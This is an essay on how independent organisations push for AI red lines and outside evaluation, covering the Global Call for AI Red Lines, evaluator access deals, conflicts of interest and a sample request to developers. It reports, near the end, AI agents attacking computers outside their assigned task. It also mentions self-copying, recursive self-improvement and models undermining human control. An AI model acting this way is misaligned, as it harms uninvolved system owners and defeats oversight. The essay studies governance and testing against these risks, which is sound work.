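The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. They had not done so by early December and will almost certainly miss the deadline. Guterres's new timetable runs until November 2027. The September statement comes closest to what the Call asked for, but it leaves the thresholds for later negotiations. Governments could start with a red line against uncontrolled self-copying by AI systems, which the scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 wanted to rule out and which would threaten the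 country that allowed it as well as everyone else.

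## What independent organisations can do to bring these schemes about

Independent organisations, such as charities and research institutes, cannot force a company to accept a red line or admit an evaluator, but they can make the terms clearer, so that companies and governments find them easier to accept and harder to refuse quietly. They do this in roughly ten ways, from writing a precise question to filing a legal complaint. There is little evidence of the effect of these methods, mainly because nobody can observe what a company would have done without being asked.

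### Asking, ranking and collecting signatures

A useful request is precise enough for a company to accept or refuse. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* suggests describing clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable conduct, then using worked cases to narrow the grey area between them. The AI Evaluator Forum did something similar in September 2026 when it asked for the access that a company's own senior risk assessors have, so anyone could see that OpenAI's November agreements offered less.

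An organisation can also ask every developer the same questions, then publish the replies and name the developers that did not reply. The Future of Life Institute does this for its AI Safety Index. The public learned from its survey that OpenAI had no written rule on reporting serious incidents to outsiders.

Ranking the companies lets newspapers report such replies in one line. The Index gave Anthropic the top mark, a C+, in both July 2025 and July 2026, so a year of grading did not visibly raise the top mark, though companies might have done worse without it.

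A letter with many signatures, such as the Global Call for AI Red Lines, shows that a demand has support beyond the group that wrote it, but signing takes little effort.

### Writing standards and laws

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard gives evaluators a ready-made list of terms to ask for. METR staff contributed to it and to STREAM, a standard for what developers should disclose about their tests for chemical and biological weapons risks. The early users the Forum cites are all evaluators, so AEF-1's effect on what evaluators ask for is clearer than its effect on what developers will accept.

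Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing auditing before the science is ready to support it. Companies rarely make structured claims that an outsider could check, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. She wants companies to publish their evidence so that researchers can work out what a good standard would contain. Her approach seems right for loss of control, but evaluators already know enough to standardise simpler matters, such as who may edit a report.

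Some groups draft legislation themselves. Fathom developed the idea of licensed private verifiers, which now appears in the FRONTIER Act and has also reached California law. In September 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio, the state's governor signed a law by state senator Jerry McNerney that sets standards for such organisations, and another that creates a registry of evaluators.

The effect of testimony is harder to trace. In September 2024 Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a former OpenAI board member, recommended outside audits and whistleblower protection to a Senate subcommittee. Eight months later, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers. But a former OpenAI employee had testified at the same hearing, and other employees had been campaigning for months, so nobody can say how much Toner's testimony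 contributed to the bill.

### Employees, complaints and private talks

The AI Whistleblower Initiative helps employees who are worried about what they see at work, for instance by letting them ask outside experts questions anonymously. This advice could matter a good deal because an employee may not know which disclosures the law protects, though there is little public evidence of its effect because it is confidential.

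Independent organisations can also draw attention to possible violations by complaining publicly. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied, because the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. Only the attorney general can bring a case under SB 53, so a watchdog can supply evidence and publicity but cannot get a ruling by itself.

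Evaluators have gained the deepest access through private negotiation. METR negotiated agreements with four developers for its *Frontier Risk Report*, with advice from the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026). But the public does not see what an evaluator conceded in exchange for access.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, run the Global Call. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, helped organise it. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced it at a high-level UN meeting in September 2025 (CeSIA and The Future Society, 2025). It started with more than 200 prominent signatories and 50 organisations, and the campaign's website, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, now lists more than 300 signatories and 90 organisations.

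Some signatories work in the industry, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as a company, although by June 2026 it had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. Signing was consistent with not publishing the framework, because the Call is addressed to governments and does not commit companies to anything.

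The organisers proposed a series of steps to meet their deadline. Governments would endorse initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, then define clear and verifiable ones at a UN dialogue in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of ministers would open talks on a treaty.

In its first six months, the campaign held six workshops in five countries and drew diplomats from more than twenty. One took place alongside a London conference of over 140 people, described in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026). The same six subjects came up at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. The organisers take this as a sign of possible agreement, though they chose whom to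 invite.

Officials were using similar language by September 2026. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) reported that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wanted common safety limits and independent verification. Finland and Norway then led the joint call for control of frontier AI, and the UN secretary-general welcomed it, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). But in his General Assembly speech, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported.

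On 24 September the organisers and a third group published a narrower request, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself) until it can be done safely. They also want an independent authority with enforcement powers, and auditors who choose the scope of their own tests. Four days later the statement listed 22 organisations and nine individuals. It had been open for much less time than the Call, but some of the Call's supporters may also have been unwilling to endorse a specific limit.

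The allies then split over tactics. AI Safety Connect, SaferAI and Yoshua Bengio's LawZero signed the Paris call in November, according to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026). CeSIA criticised the call as too weak, as Stanciuc reported. The split may have been useful, since the signatories can take part in later talks while CeSIA presses for stronger terms from outside.

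The campaign has helped to put red lines on the diplomatic agenda, but governments have not agreed on any. It is hard to credit the campaign alone for getting them onto the agenda, because scientists in Beijing and companies in Seoul had already used the same ideas in 2024.

### The 2024 letter on independent research

In March 2024, a group of researchers published an open letter asking AI companies to protect independent researchers who test their models. To test whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice, researchers have to ask it for dangerous advice. *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney often prohibited such research. The companies could suspend a researcher's account, which would end the study.

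The letter, which hundreds of people signed, asked companies for two protections. The first was a promise not to sue researchers who worked in good faith and followed accepted rules for disclosing flaws. The second was protection for those researchers' accounts, with independent reviewers helping to decide who qualified so that a company could not favour friendly researchers.

OpenAI gave the clearest response. After seeing an early draft of the proposal, it extended its existing legal protection for security researchers to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety, although the scope remained unclear. The letter gave the companies no deadline for replying, so there was no simple record of which ones had refused.

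In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt this kind of AI research from the law against bypassing digital locks. But signatories to the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators who study their riskiest models after release, provided the evaluators meet certain conditions. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, so three of the six companies named in 2024 have now accepted part of the request. Their promise is narrower than the one the letter asked for, because it covers only evaluators to whom the companies have granted access, not everyone who buys an account.

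Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the letter, was later a vice-chair in the drafting of the code, though in the group that dealt with transparency and copyright. It is plausible, but not established, that the letter influenced the code through him.

### What caused Anthropic's October terms

Anthropic announced its generous terms for METR 27 days after the evaluators' letter of September 2026, but several of the terms predated the letter, so it cannot be credited with them. METR had published its *Frontier Risk Report* in May without needing the companies' approval, and Dario Amodei promised evaluators freedom from editorial control six days before the letter appeared. The letter opens by welcoming such promises.

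There were other pressures too. AI agents had attacked outside companies, six developers had signed the White House Accord, and Reuters had been asking about the contracts. Anthropic cited its own September pledge and the accord as background to the announcement, but a company has little reason to say that critics changed its mind. NDTV reported that METR published proposals for such arrangements on 14 October, only a day before the announcement. METR's team had already started work at Anthropic by the time of the announcement, so any influence METR had must have come earlier and in private.

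Suppose Anthropic had a 60% chance of offering these terms without the letter and a 75% chance with it, and that the letter never discouraged the company from offering them. If Anthropic received the letter and offered the terms, the probability that the letter made the difference is (75 − 60)/75, or 20%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate that a letter can be well worth writing even if it probably did not cause the result.

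Dated drafts of the contract would be much better evidence. If a restriction was still there on 17 September and disappeared the following week, the letter would look important. If the restriction disappeared when reporters started calling, press attention would be the better explanation. Negotiators on both sides could also say which arguments they had used. Comparing companies helps a little. OpenAI received the same letter and faced more pressure over the Hugging Face attack, yet it offered less in November. Neither the letter nor public alarm was enough on its own, and METR's long working relationship with Anthropic may have mattered more than either.

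### Advocating and evaluating at the same time

An evaluator that campaigns for tougher rules may lose its access to companies, or at least look biased, but if it keeps quiet, it leaves the companies to write the rules. California assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

The four organisations in the table handle this conflict differently.

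| Organisation | What it asks for in public | What it needs from developers | How it handles the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Private staff interviews, prompt publication and openness about redactions | Internal models, records and free usage | Takes no payment for assessments; discloses conflicts it cannot remove |
| Apollo Research | Access equivalent to an employee's | Code, data and approved staff | Explains how limits on access affect its conclusions |
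| AVERI | Outside audits for every frontier developer | Little, since it studies audits | Presents itself as a research institute, not an auditor |
| Future of Life Institute | A ban on superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | Survey answers; most of its evidence is public | Has outside experts give the grades and publishes the evidence |

METR calls accurate and impartial assessment its "highest priority". Its public requests mostly concern the conditions of its own work, and Charles Foster, a member of its policy staff, signed the September letter in a personal capacity. This boundary is sensible because an evaluator can ask for the right to publish without taking a position on whether a company should stop training a model.

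METR also has a less obvious conflict of interest, because it has helped companies develop their safety policies and also assesses the risks those policies are meant to control. Accountants call this a self-review threat, since people tend to judge work they helped produce leniently. METR could reduce it by having different staff do the two jobs, or by declining to advise a company it is about to assess.

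Apollo publicly asked for more access than it later accepted. This is awkward but honest, because readers can compare what it asked for with what it accepted. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) loses no access by campaigning, but it still has an interest in finding that audits work.

In *Statement*, the Future of Life Institute's response to September's UN debate, Aguirre (2026) welcomed world leaders' calls for coordination but wanted practical solutions. The Institute has the most freedom to campaign because it can grade a company without the company's permission, but a company with a bad grade can dismiss the grade as campaigning. Evaluators and campaigners can partly make up for each other's weaknesses if evaluators publish enough evidence for campaigners to use.

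### Objections to the organisations themselves

The public does not elect the groups that campaign for these schemes or evaluate models. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* quotes METR's president, Chris Painter, as saying that it is accountable to "the public and the public's well-being", but the public cannot vote him out. Campaigners can fairly reply that nothing they ask for happens unless a company or an elected government agrees. They can also point to a spring 2026 Carnegie Endowment survey in which roughly three in four Californians said the government should require testing of advanced models. This defence is weaker for an evaluator whose findings could stop a release, so such an evaluator should hold a public licence that officials can withdraw.

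Critics also point to METR's donors. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reports that METR raised $71 million in six months, partly from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement whose members have long worried about AI. METR refuses donations even from employees of the companies it evaluates, but Trump's adviser David Sacks has questioned its ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic.

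*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that friendships matter as much as money to an evaluator's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. METR's critical review of Anthropic in May is some evidence of independence, but does not prove it. METR could keep people with close ties off the relevant assessments, as accounting firms do, though there are so few qualified evaluators that this might leave some teams very small.

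Another objection is that these organisations care too much about catastrophe. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed outside assessment system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' practices. Unfair hiring was not among the six subjects that recurred in the Global Call's workshops.

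Reserving red lines for irreversible harms is reasonable if ordinary law deals with other harms, as defenders of this approach usually say it can. But legislators have limited time, and a campaign that takes up that time with catastrophic risk may delay rules on problems people already have.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode, The Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute. It issued the subpoenas during a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of its founders, was trying to block its change of corporate structure. Nathan Calvin of Encode said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home to serve a subpoena for private messages about SB 53, which Encode was supporting. He accused OpenAI of using the case to intimidate critics.

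OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, and that the company wanted to know who was funding the groups that took his side. Encode and The Midas Project both said Musk did not fund them.

A company in a lawsuit may fairly ask who paid for a brief against it, but it is much harder to see why OpenAI needed messages about a state bill. Whatever OpenAI intended, a group with a few staff has to find a lawyer to answer such a demand, and other groups may decide that criticism is too expensive.

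### A model request to a developer

The invented one-page request below concerns a danger that became real in the summer of 2026, when AI agents attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task.

An independent organisation can send every frontier developer the same request to accept a red line and third-party testing, and publish all the replies. For example, the request could ask developers not to give an AI agent internet access if it attacks computers outside its assigned task. Using a stolen password on such a computer would count as an attack but reading a public web page would not, and the evaluator would decide cases in between and publish its reasons. Before the agent first gets internet access, the evaluator would test the version the developer plans to run by giving it 600 varied tasks that it cannot complete honestly, on a sealed network. After one confirmed attack, the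 developer would withhold internet access until a corrected version passed a new set of tasks. The developer would choose the evaluator from three organisations listed in the request. The evaluator would have no other business with the developer, which could not end the evaluator's work early. The evaluator would publish its report within 30 days of the test, without the developer's approval. The developer could remove trade secrets, personal data and details that would help an attacker, and the report would state whether the removals affect its conclusions. Developers would answer "accept", "accept with this change" or "refuse" to each of the terms on the limit, test, withholding of access, evaluator and publication, with up to 100 words of explanation. A request sent on 4 January 2027 could ask for replies by 29 January and for testing to begin by 1 April. The organisation would publish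 the replies unedited on 1 February, with "no answer" for any developer that sent nothing.

By the rule of three, 600 clean trials support a claim that the agent attacks in fewer than 0.5% of such tasks. A developer could fairly object that the test is too strict, because an agent that attacks only once in 1,000 tasks would fail it about 45% of the time (the chance of at least one attack in 600 tasks is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰).

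The developer might therefore accept term 2 with a change that allows one attack. The same agent would then pass about 88% of the time, but a pass would show only that the true rate is below about 0.8%. The organisation could publish that reply beside the others and let readers decide whether the change is reasonable. A developer that accepts the limit but refuses term 5 is making a different choice, and readers could see that from its answer. "No answer" is weaker evidence than a refusal, since a company may ignore letters from people it doesn't know, so the organisation should send the request again before drawing any conclusion.
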